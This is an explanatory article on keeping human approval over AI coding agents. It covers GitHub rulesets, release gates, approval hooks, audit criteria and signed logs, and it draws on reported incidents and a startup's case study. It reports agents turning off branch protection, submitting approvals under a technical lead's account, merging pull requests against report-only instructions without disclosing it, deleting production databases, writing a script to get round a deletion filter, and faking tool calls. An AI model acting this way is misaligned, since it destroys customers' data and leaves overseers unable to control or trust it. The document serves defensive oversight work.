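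Copilot can also start work from a Microsoft Teams conversation, where several people may shape the task before someone with write access triggers it. According to Digital Magazin's *GitHub: Dritte Freigabe für Copilot-PRs aus Teams*, administrators have been able to require an additional approval for such pull requests since August 2026. That seems sensible, because colleagues who took part in the conversation are less independent as reviewers.

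The refund change passes through the merge queue, and the engineer requests the release. The deployment stops at the production environment. The release manager rejects the deployment because a holiday sale starts in an hour and the payments team has nobody on duty that evening. The code is fine, and its approvals remain valid. The engineer starts a new deployment the next morning, and the release manager approves it.

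### What remains after release

Some faults appear only when customers use the software. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. The study found nearly twice as many critical runtime issues from AI-generated code as from peer-reviewed code written by engineers. Because the engineers' code had been reviewed, the gap could come partly from the review.

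During a staged rollout, a program can compare the new version's results with the old version's. The team chooses thresholds in advance, and if the new version crosses one, the program sends customers back to the old version without waiting for a person. How well this works depends heavily on how many cases the program has to compare.

Suppose the shop handles 20,000 card payments an hour, 2% of them normally fail, and the new version gets 1% of the traffic. In an average hour, the new version will process 200 payments, and 4 will fail. The team sets the threshold at 10 failures an hour. If failures are independent of each other, a healthy version raises a false alarm in fewer than 1% of hours. But a faulty version that doubles the failure rate averages only 8 failures an hour and reaches the threshold in just 28% of hours.

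Over six hours, the expected numbers are 24 failures for a healthy version and 48 for the faulty one. A threshold of 38 catches the fault about 94% of the time, still with less than a 1% chance of a false alarm. This is why the shop put a six-hour timer on the full release. It could also send 6% of payments to the new version and get its result in an hour, but that would expose more customers at once.

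Failure rates would never have revealed the split refunds, because each payment succeeds. To catch them, the shop needs to monitor the business rule itself and raise an alarm if any order is refunded more than €100 without a clerk's approval. This alarm needs no statistics and would go off at the first split claim. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and it can't be based on the same misreading as the code.

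GitHub's custom protection rules, still in public preview, let outside services such as the monitoring service Datadog approve or block a deployment. The shop could have its monitoring service approve the full release only if the small rollout stayed within its limits, and also require the release manager's approval.

The release gate can also delay a rollback. If the job that redeploys the old version targets the protected environment, it must wait for the approver and the timer too. A six-hour wait is useful before a full release, but it can prolong an outage. The shop can avoid the wait by keeping the old version running and redirecting customers to it, or by putting the new refund rule behind a feature flag that the engineer on duty can switch off.

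### Emergency bypass

Sometimes only new code will help, for example when attackers are using a flaw that also exists in the old version. Rulesets have a bypass list for such cases. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, the list can include administrators, teams, applications and even everyone with write permission, though adding everyone with write permission would defeat the list's purpose. Until May 2026, a company had to create a team or role to give one person this power. GitHub (2026) then allowed individuals to be added, so the shop can list the two senior engineers who share emergency duty.

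The type of bypass permission in a GitHub ruleset affects what others can check later. Anyone with the "always allow" setting can push code straight to main. The "for pull requests only" setting lets them merge without approval, but they must first open a pull request, which leaves a clear trail. GitHub added another type, the exemption, in September 2025. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes an ordinary bypass as a "break glass" action with prominent audit signals, whereas an exemption "silently skips enforcement". GitHub intends exemptions for trusted automation, such as bots that move large amounts of code. A coding agent should not be exempt, because reviewers could then no longer use the ruleset to refuse its changes.

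GitHub describes no expiry date for membership of the bypass list, so members keep their bypass power until an administrator removes them. The organization has to set its own limit, for instance by updating the list whenever a different person takes over emergency duty.

The release gate can be bypassed in fewer situations. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains that a bypass works only while a job is waiting, and that the person enters a reason and confirms. All administrators can bypass the gate by default. The shop could turn this off for production and list enough release managers that one is always available, since an urgent release needs only one of them to approve it.

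The riskiest way to bypass approval is to turn off the rules altogether. *Who Approved This?* describes this happening at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. GitHub required a passing test and approval from someone other than the author, but during an urgent security repair around the end of September 2026, agents switched enforcement off for individual merges and then on again. While enforcement is off, it is off for everyone, so a colleague's unrelated change can also merge without approval.

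Bashi AI's rules also covered only main and the production branch. On 14 October, an agent took less than a minute to merge a chain of dependent pull requests into one another through working branches, which the company had deliberately left unprotected. This broke no rule, but it shows how quickly an agent can combine work where no gate exists.

GitHub's settings record a bypass but do not require anyone to review the change afterwards. The shop could require an engineer who took no part in the emergency to review the change by the end of the next working day, as if it had not yet merged, and either approve it or have it reverted. The same engineer would confirm that all the protections are back on and consider whether the emergency justified the bypass, which a missed deadline would not.

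That review only covers the bypasses that people know about. To find the others, the Bashi AI study checked for every merge whether someone other than the author had approved the exact code that merged and whether the test had passed on it beforehand. Excluding automated package updates, 24 of 332 merges from 28 September to 16 October lacked this evidence, and four of those were never approved at all. After 3 October, when enforcement stayed on, all 263 such merges into main met both conditions. This is one small company's account of itself, but the check took only about a thousand read-only queries for 786 pull requests, so a company could run it every night.

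The agents at Bashi AI could turn off the protection because they worked through the technical lead's account, which had permission to administer it. Giving agents an account without that permission removes the simplest way to turn the protection off. A company can also define its rulesets for the whole organization. GitHub does not let anyone edit those from an individual repository's settings.

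## What stops an agent that can change production directly?

The agents at Bashi AI had to switch off a rule before they could merge without approval, but an agent that holds credentials for live systems doesn't need to merge code to change them. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system uses to check who is making a request and what they may do. With the right ones, an agent can delete a database or rebuild a server without proposing any code, so there is no pull request for a reviewer to refuse.

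In the online shop, the coding agent asked permission to look up past refunds in the payments database. If the engineer had agreed and provided a key that could also delete records, the agent could have erased the refund history while it was still planning the change. Branch protection and the release gate would not have prevented this, even though both would have been on. The operator behind Amazon's retail outage of 5 March 2026 could bypass review in a similar way.

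### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours. Deleting an environment and rebuilding it from its written description is an ordinary way to repair a test system, but in production it leaves customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

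Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It says the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

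An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task. The spokesperson added that Kiro by default requests authorization before any action. But even if Kiro did ask, an engineer already using it would have answered. According to The Decoder, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

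Amazon argues that the same deletion could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It is right about the permission, since a narrower role would have prevented the deletion whoever attempted it. But the broad permission doesn't explain why the agent treated deletion as a sensible repair. Companies should probably still fix permissions first, because they can limit a role much more reliably than they can predict an agent's choices.

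AWS says it added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder also lists staff training. The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access to production and the engineer's agent then uses that access to delete something, nobody has reviewed the deletion itself.

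The cloud-cost consultant Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. A role with narrower permissions, however, takes up no reviewer's time after setup.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

Replit is a platform where customers build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing may change the production systems.

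Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr. But the freeze existed only as text in his conversation with the agent, and Replit gave him no way to enforce it. The platform also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent that could change test records could therefore delete real ones, and no approval step outside the conversation prevented this.

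The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Fortune reports that the agent also "admitted" to panicking. That admission is poor evidence of what went wrong, because agents generate such explanations when asked, and this agent was wrong even about the rollback function.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. The database separation is stricter because, according to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and sees its data through a read-only copy.

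The agent's changes to the structure of the development database can still reach production when the customer publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer test them on a copy, and applies them only after the customer approves. Separating the development and production databases has in effect turned a direct change into a proposal the customer can refuse. The customer still has to read the proposal carefully, because if the agent has renamed a column and the customer doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in the old column.

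### An approval given on the wrong facts

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is Alexey Grigorev's account of a deletion on 26 February 2026. Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it manages in a state file.

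Against Claude Code's advice, Grigorev put a second website into the same Terraform project as the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. With no record of existing infrastructure, Terraform started to create everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then proposed having Terraform delete everything listed in the file at once instead of removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let it go ahead. Terraform deleted the platform's database, servers and network, along with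 two and a half years of students' coursework.

Grigorev had full authority, saw this action coming and could have stopped it. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he had turned off the agent's permission checks and did not know the state file had changed. A prompt would have given him another chance to refuse, but he would have learned nothing new from one that named only the action. He needed a fresh list of what Terraform was about to delete, including the production database.

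Grigorev now has the agent generate a plan, reads it, and runs the commands himself. A larger company could let a program carry out the deletion, as long as it deletes only what is on the list the approver saw.

### A token that opened everything

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that some rental companies then could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it hit a credentials problem and tried to solve it without asking.

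The hosting company, Railway, published its own explanation, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token on the user's machine that had no early expiry date and gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within a project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to pick.

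| Case | Permission that was too broad | Separation that was missing | Approval that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | The engineer's role allowed more than AWS expected | None reported | A second person's agreement |
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent could delete live records | Development and customers shared a database | Any step outside the conversation |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The agent could delete the whole platform | Two projects shared one state file | Grigorev agreed without knowing what the file contained |
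| PocketOS, April 2026 | The token opened the whole account | An agent working in staging could reach production | Any confirmation of the deletion |

A company can prevent much of this by giving each agent its own identity, with permission to do only what its task requires. In the shop, the agent that rewrites the refund rule could have an account that can only read a copy of the payments data and push code to one branch. It would not inherit the engineer's access. If the task needs more access, the agent has to request it, and a person can refuse.

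Credentials should also expire quickly. If a token lasts an hour, an agent that finds it on a laptop three weeks later can't use it. Railway's newer connection for AI tools works roughly this way. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may reach, and the tool then receives short-lived tokens. But expiry does little to stop an agent from misusing a token it has just received. The damage at PocketOS took nine seconds, so the token's scope matters more than its lifetime.

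If an agent's account has no permission to delete files, the agent can't use that account to delete them, however it writes the deletion. A filter that forbids particular commands is weaker, because it has to anticipate every way to write a deletion. Grigorev gave Rootly a second-hand example from a social-media post, in which a filter blocked an agent from deleting files and the agent wrote a small program that deleted them anyway.

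Complete separation takes more work. Grigorev says he would use separate cloud accounts for development and production if he had a team for each service. Because he works alone, he has put the two websites into separate Terraform projects but kept them in one account. That is defensible for a small business that can survive a day offline, but it would be a poor choice for the shop's payments service.

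### Making deletions reversible

Railway's dashboard already held a deleted volume, the storage that holds a database, for 48 hours before erasing it. But the agent sent its request to Railway's API, the interface for other programs, where deletion was immediate. A company checking its own protections should therefore test the interfaces an agent would use as well as the ones people use.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. Such delays are often better than an approval step, since they don't slow anyone down on an ordinary day and still work when the approver has misunderstood the request. They help only if someone notices the deletion before the time runs out and the agent doesn't have permission to shorten the delay or permanently delete the data itself.

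The shop cannot recall a refund once the customer's bank has paid it out, or an email that has gone to 50,000 people, so a person needs to approve such actions beforehand. The request should state what will happen in terms the approver can check, for example "pay 212 refunds totalling €18,400", so that an unexpected number stands out.

Backups are the last protection, and in two of these cases the deletion affected them as well. Grigorev found that the nightly copies of his database had disappeared with it. AWS support found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. At PocketOS, the backups also appeared to be gone. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover several months of data, whereas Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all of it. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей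 ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described another deletion, after which backups restored only part of the data.

A backup should therefore sit in storage that the agent's credentials cannot open. Grigorev now exports a copy every night to files that do not depend on the database or on Terraform. He tests the backups with a program that builds a new database from the latest backup each night and runs a simple query on it. He also switched on deletion protection, but notes that anyone with sufficient permissions can remove it. Anyone with sufficient permissions can probably delete his exported files too, as long as they stay in the same cloud account.

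Even a perfect backup lacks the data written after it was made. Grigorev's database disappeared at about 11 pm, and AWS had made the last nightly copy at 2 am, 21 hours earlier. If the shop relied only on nightly copies and handled 20,000 payments an hour, it would lose the records of about 420,000 payments in a deletion at that time of day.

### A release gate for an insurer's portal

An approval hook lets a person refuse an agent's action before it happens. The hook is a script that runs whenever the agent is about to use a certain tool, and it can allow the action, block it, or ask the person running the session to decide. Anthropic has published an example for an insurer that releases its customer portal to a development system, then to staging, then to production.

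The script allows every release to the development system. For staging, it prompts the person at the keyboard for approval and reminds them to approve only if they own the release. It skips the prompt when the automated pipeline releases code from the main branch, because someone has already approved the merge.

To release code to production, the agent has to supply the number of a change ticket. The script looks up the ticket in the insurer's change-management system and checks that a release manager has approved it for exactly this version of the code. If the agent tries to release the portal without a ticket, the script blocks the attempt and returns a message explaining how to open one and who has to approve it. Once the release manager has approved the ticket, the agent can release the portal. If an engineer corrects even one line after the approval but before the release, the code gets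 a new version number and the old approval no longer counts.

Whether a hook asks or blocks determines who holds the veto. If it asks, the question goes to the person running the session, who is usually the person who wants the result. If the decision belongs to a release manager, the hook has to block until it finds the manager's recorded approval. When Claude Code runs with nobody present to answer a question, it treats the lack of an answer as a refusal.

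In the example, Claude Code also blocks a release if the hook script cannot start, takes too long or has no rule for the release tool. This can be a nuisance on an ordinary Windows laptop, where the sample script doesn't run without an added Linux layer, so Claude Code blocks every release, even to the development system. For production, blocking is the right default, since the opposite setting would let an agent release changes whenever the script crashed.

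### Keeping the hook out of an engineer's reach

A team can store its hooks in the project's settings, next to the code. But any engineer can then turn them all off in their local settings, or edit their copy of the hook script to allow everything. An engineer facing a deadline may be tempted to do so. An agent that can write to those files could make the same edits.

Anthropic therefore recommends putting essential hooks in managed settings, which a company's platform or IT team controls and which override an engineer's own settings. The hook script belongs in a folder that only an administrator can change. The example also tells Claude Code to ignore almost all hooks from other sources. This disables useful hooks that teams have written, such as one that stops an agent from editing tests while it fixes a fault. The platform team has to add those to the managed settings to keep them.

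A company can send the settings to laptops from Anthropic's admin console or install them with its device-management software. An engineer can get around the console's settings on a laptop that the company doesn't manage, so Anthropic considers device management the stronger option. But by default, Claude Code checks the console first, and if it finds even one policy setting there, it ignores nearly all of the installed ones without a warning. An administrator who changes something unrelated in the console could therefore switch off the release gate by accident.

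The gate also covers only the release tools. The agent at PocketOS sent a request directly to the company's hosting provider, which a hook of this kind would not have detected. Anthropic's sample settings address that route separately by running the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can contact only approved network addresses and cannot read the usual folders for cloud keys. Under the sandbox's default settings, commands can read most of the machine, including those folders.

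Even a managed hook can allow a production release it should block. The sample script identifies the environment by the deployment server's name, but whoever adds a server chooses its name, so a server called "dev" could lead to production. An engineer can also make the script allow a production release by tampering with the session it runs in. And if the agent can write to the ticket system, it can approve its own ticket.

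These weaknesses support Kainan and Hershman's argument for placing the final decision outside the software that surrounds the agent. Anthropic similarly advises companies to have the production server check the ticket too. A release without an approved ticket then fails at the server, whatever settings the engineer's laptop has loaded. The hook is still useful because it stops the agent sooner and gives it instructions for getting approval.

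## What must the logs record to show that a person decided?

An agent that can approve its own ticket could get past the insurer's release gate, which only checks for a recorded approval. A gate that relies on GitHub approvals has the same weakness. GitHub records the account, code version, verdict and time for each approval, and the reader has to assume that a person was using the account.

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, distinguish between who executes a merge and who decides on it. They reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools on GitHub and found 54 that an automated account had merged. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the automated account was probably only carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and GitHub's event history looks the same whether someone told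 the repository to merge automatically once the tests passed, an administrator waived the rules, or an agent decided alone.

Chung and Hassan therefore treat those 21 merges as an upper limit on how often an agent decided alone, and conclude that the authority to merge remains almost entirely human. But they count an account as automated only if GitHub labels it a bot or its login contains a word such as "copilot" or "claude". An agent that uses an engineer's ordinary account counts as human, so the true number could be higher than 21. Their data, mostly from the second and third quarters of 2025, cannot show how often this happened.

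### Approvals under the technical lead's name

Agents at the startup Bashi AI switched branch protection off and on every day. Bashi's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accounting firm reports on a service company's controls. An auditor could pick any change and ask who had approved it.

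The technical lead, Adam Manji, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some sessions wrote code, one kept track of the work and ran the merges, and another reviewed the two engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Manji's sessions mostly used his GitHub account. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had an account of its own.

Manji's study, *Who Approved This?*, covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. It associates 657 of them with agents. An explicit marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author, appeared on 229, and the other 428 had no marker but came from Manji's account. To check the inference that agents were involved in the unmarked pull requests, Manji searched the saved session transcripts for the commands that had opened them. Transcripts were available for the period in which 342 of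 the 428 merged, and Manji found the commands for 330 of those.

Manji then matched approvals and merges on GitHub to commands in the transcripts. A direct command had to come no more than ten minutes before the event, but a script that waited for tests could come up to four hours before it. A hand check of 15 matched approvals and 15 matched merges found one error, among the merges.

From 28 September, when the team began working under its review rule, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, excluding automated package updates. An agent submitted all 86 approvals. The same account made 317 of the 332 merges, and all but seven of them trace to an agent or to a script that agents ran. Chung and Hassan's method would probably have classified all 317 as human.

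From 3 October, enforcement stayed on, and all 263 merges into main had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. The study shows whose approval each merge rested on:

| Source of the valid approval | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, with agent markers | 57 |
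| Manji's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, without markers | 14 |

For 71 merges, or 27%, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted in Manji's name. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the code. GitHub's record would show an engineer proposing a change and the technical lead approving it.

Nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The reviewing session examined the engineer's code, checked that the tests had passed on the latest version, and approved it, as Manji had intended. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and had a session relay them, and had left others to sessions with instructions to look for faults. But Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided any of the 71 approvals.

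The other 192 merges may not have had purely human approval either. The transcripts came only from Manji's computer, so they do not show what the engineers' agents did. One engineer reported that agents drafted the reviews and that the engineer checked the agents' findings before posting.

This evidence comes from three people and one repository, and continuous enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. No auditor has assessed the evidence. Another company could easily find a share far from 27%. But a single case is enough to show that GitHub's record of an approval looks the same whether a person or an agent submitted it.

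### How the study tested each merge

Manji's test for merges that bypassed the rule uses only GitHub's own records and has four steps.

1. Take the last version of the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that version, given before the merge from an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody may have dismissed it.
3. List every run of the required check on that version that started before the merge, including reruns, and take the one that started last.
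4. Confirm that this run succeeded and that it finished before the merge.

A merge passes if it has both the approval and the successful run. Before the team began to work under the rule, only 103 of 391 merges passed. The required check had usually succeeded, but 264 merges had no prior approval from a second account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier version.

The chain of pull requests that an agent merged on 14 October shows why the exact version matters. An engineer had approved all eight pull requests, each of which built on the one below. Starting from the top, the agent merged seven of them, each into the one below. Each merge added code to the pull request below, so the engineer's approval of that one now applied to an older version. The tests on the new versions did not start until 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. Six of the seven therefore failed Manji's test. Their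 checks all passed eventually, but too late to justify the merges.

The company's rule did apply once the combined change reached main. GitHub cancelled the old approval, and the engineer had to approve 1,325 changed lines in 56 files as a whole.

The test also exposed an error in the company's own records. On 1 October, during the emergency repair, enforcement was off and a merge script was the only remaining safeguard. After a rerun of a failed job, the script read GitHub's summary status for the pull request instead of the required check itself, and treated everything as passed. It merged four pull requests. The change log listed all four as successful, but the check had failed on three and had not started on the fourth. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the code may well have been fine. But an auditor who relied on the change log would have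 wrongly believed that the check had passed on all four pull requests.

All 71 merges with agent-submitted approvals passed Manji's test. The test can show that a second account approved the right version in time, but not whether a person decided or what that person read. It also cannot show what the required check contained at the time. Bashi AI split its check into several parallel jobs on 7 October and kept the old name, so passes on 6 and 8 October refer to different arrangements of tests.

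### Conditions and instructions that nothing enforced

On 16 October, an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". The precondition was a fix for a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes then merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later proposed the fix separately for one of them.

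The engineer had decided to accept the code only once it had the fix. The written review contained that decision, but the gate counted only the approval. The engineer needed to withhold approval until the fix was in, or request changes. A company can also tell its reviewers that any condition written in an approval has no effect.

Instructions to agents were no more reliable. On 19 August, an agent session started a second agent for a research task, with instructions to report and take no action. The second agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, and Manji found out from a routine query.

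After incidents like this, Manji wrote standing corrections into files for later sessions to read. Of 45 corrections written between 21 September and 8 October, a technical mechanism fully enforced 3 and partly enforced 7. The other 35 existed only as text. The exact split is uncertain because Manji sorted the corrections with a model's help and nobody repeated the sorting. Even a generous recount, though, would leave most without enforcement.

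The review rule was enforceable, but the agents could suspend it, and every change to the protection settings in the transcripts came from an agent session. A company that can't rule out agents changing these settings needs to log changes to them as well as to the code. GitHub's settings pages show only the current rules, not those in force on the day of a merge. Bashi AI's plan did not include access to the organization-wide audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write.

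### What CC8.1 asks for

SOC 2 audits use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1 in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a company to authorize, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to its software, data and infrastructure in line with its objectives. Under the criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", which describe good practice. They include authorizing a change before anyone develops it, testing and approving it before it takes effect, and having a process for urgent changes.

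The 2020 text does not say who must give the approval. AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, interprets the revision to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work. AAFCPAs (2023), another accounting firm, notes that a company can satisfy a criterion without having a control for every point of focus.

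A company therefore has some freedom in how it meets CC8.1, but the auditor will test the controls it says it has. Bashi AI's evidence was approval by a second account. If the company says that a second engineer approves every change, the 71 merges do not support the claim. If it says that an agent may approve certain changes under the technical lead's authority, the merges might be acceptable, and the auditor could ask what the agent checks and who is responsible for its mistakes. Manji plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description, the company's account of its service and controls for the auditor. That seems right, because 43 of the 71 changes had reached production by 16 October and the auditor could pick any of them to test.

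The advice against testing one's own work also applies to agents. If the online shop's reviewer reads only the code of the refund change and relies on the agent's tests, a person has approved the change, but only the agent has tested it.

In the last days before 3 October, 17 of Bashi AI's merges into main or production broke the company's rule. The team approved 13 afterwards and never approved the other four. Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure more leniently than no approval. This fits AICPA's separate point of focus for urgent changes.

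### A stricter standard in SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for judging how trustworthy a piece of software's origins are, is much more specific about people than CC8.1. SLSA's *Source*, the specification for managing source code, defines a "trusted person" as a human the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. At Level 4, the highest, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch. Either one uploads it and the other reviews it, or both review it.

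Under this definition, if Copilot uploads the refund change from its own account, there is no human uploader, so two people have to review it. If the agent works through an engineer's account, the platform will count the engineer as uploader even if the engineer hasn't read the code. An agent that approves through a person's account does not satisfy the definition, which depends on who acts, not on whose login they use. SLSA lets organizations make a standing exception for a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates packages, but only if no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. A general-purpose agent that follows whatever instructions an engineer types would hardly qualify.

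SLSA also requires people to approve the final version, including any corrections made during review. An approval applies to one destination, so moving reviewed code to another branch usually requires a new review.

From Level 2, the platform must produce provenance at the time of each change. Provenance is evidence of how each version came about, who contributed and which controls were in force. Records made at the time helped Bashi AI after its merge script's mistake, because the company found the failed tests in results that GitHub had recorded when the tests ran.

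Controls must also be continuous, so an organization that switches one off can claim it only from the next version after switching it back on. On that reading, Bashi AI could claim the control for its main branch from 3 October at the earliest, even if the rule had worked on some earlier days.

### Signed statements with in-toto

An auditor who receives a file of approvals a year later needs to know whether anyone has altered it. The in-toto framework, which records the steps used to produce software, addresses this with signed statements. Each statement identifies its subject, for example one version of the refund code, and makes claims about it, such as which tests it passed.

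The subject has a digest, a short code that a program calculates from the content. Changing a single character produces a different digest, so a statement about one version cannot be mistaken for a statement about another. The issuer then signs the statement with a secret key. A program can later check that an authorized signer signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

Kainan and Hershman build their record of agents' work on the in-toto format. Existing in-toto statements can link a step to its result, but they don't identify the agent sessions behind a change. Their JFrog proposal adds the sessions, the model, the tools and the company guidelines that the agent received, and cites each session's log by its digest. If a company later learns that a tool was malicious, it can look up every change that involved the tool.

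A valid signature establishes only that the signer issued the statement. As Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, the claims in it may still be false or incomplete, and a signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole statement. In one of their sample logs, the agent reports adding a request limit to a file, but the digest given for the finished file is the one SHA-256 produces for an empty file. The digest must be a placeholder, since the samples do not come from a real deployment, but a signature would still have protected it from alteration.

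Their format also covers less of the human decision than of the agent's work. It has a field for the reviewers' logins, but no standard field for when they decided or what they looked at.

### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

An agent that has misread its task may log "Checked that no order can exceed the limit" after running the wrong check. The log then contains the same mistake as the code, as the tests and summary did in the refund change.

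An agent can also leave things out or record things that never happened. The research agent at Bashi AI did not report its two merges. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Those agents were working in unusual conditions, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday coding, but a company still can't take a transcript as a reliable account of what an agent did.

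Signing the log does not solve this if the agent can use the signing key. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides from a software-security conference, makes the same argument about build jobs, the automated jobs that turn source code into a finished program. A job that can run any code and also sign its own output can sign anything. The slides suggest asking whether an attacker who had fully taken over the job could still produce a trusted statement. A company can ask the same about a coding agent, and if the answer is yes, the agent's signed log is no more trustworthy than an unsigned one.

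Kainan and Hershman want the log store and the signing key kept out of reach of any tool the agent can call. A separate program collects the log, either from events that the agent's software emits or by intercepting traffic between the agent and the model. The program can record only what passes through it, so a session that ran elsewhere will not appear in the log. The gate should treat a missing log as a failure.

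Transcripts are still worth collecting. Without them, Manji would not have learned that an agent had submitted all 86 approvals. They were convincing because Manji could match them with events GitHub had recorded independently, and because the agents' software logged the commands automatically. A summary an agent writes after its work has neither advantage.

The person has to record the decision through a channel that no agent can use. Even a perfect transcript of the agent's session can't replace this record. On GitHub, the record can be an approval from an account reserved for that person. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, but GitHub lets any account that can open pull requests also submit reviews. Agents' approvals will therefore still count unless the rules exclude them, for instance by requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as owners.

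A separate account for the agent achieves little if the engineer's login is saved on the laptop where the agent runs, because the agent could then approve its own pull request as the engineer. The shop could avoid this by having its senior payments engineers approve changes on a device where no agent runs, or by running the agents on remote machines that hold no personal credentials.

Even a team that knows about the problem may take time to fix it. Three days after the study period ended, Bashi AI's agents were still acting through Manji's account. The company intended to separate the agents from that account before the auditor tested its controls.

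### How long to keep the transcripts

By default, Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji's transcripts begin on 14 September, nearly eight weeks after the first merge in the study. If an auditor asks in December who submitted an approval in July, a company that relies on the default will have only GitHub's record of which account submitted it.

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, according to Kainan and Hershman's summary. The duty begins in December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others. It applies to high-risk systems in operation and does not automatically extend to a coding agent that helped to build another product. Most companies will therefore have to decide for themselves how long to keep a coding agent's logs, and the sensible minimum is until the auditor has finished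 with the period the logs cover.

A transcript may contain customers' data or a password that the agent came across, so keeping every transcript forever has drawbacks. The shop could keep full transcripts for changes to its payments code until the audit is over, and then delete them. In Kainan and Hershman's design, the signed statement, which lists the sessions, models and tools, would remain. Someone could still use the digest in it to verify a surviving copy of the transcript, but not to recover the transcript's contents.

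### A record of one decision

The following record covers the senior payments engineer's approval of the shop's refund change. The names and details are invented.

| Question | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Lena Fischer, senior payments engineer and owner of the refund code | Her GitHub account, which no agent can use |
| What did she decide? | To approve, with no conditions; her request for changes of 11 November is resolved | GitHub review |
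| On which version? | Commit 7d41c0e, for merging into main | GitHub review |
| When? | 12 November 2026, 10:42 UTC, before the merge | GitHub's clock |
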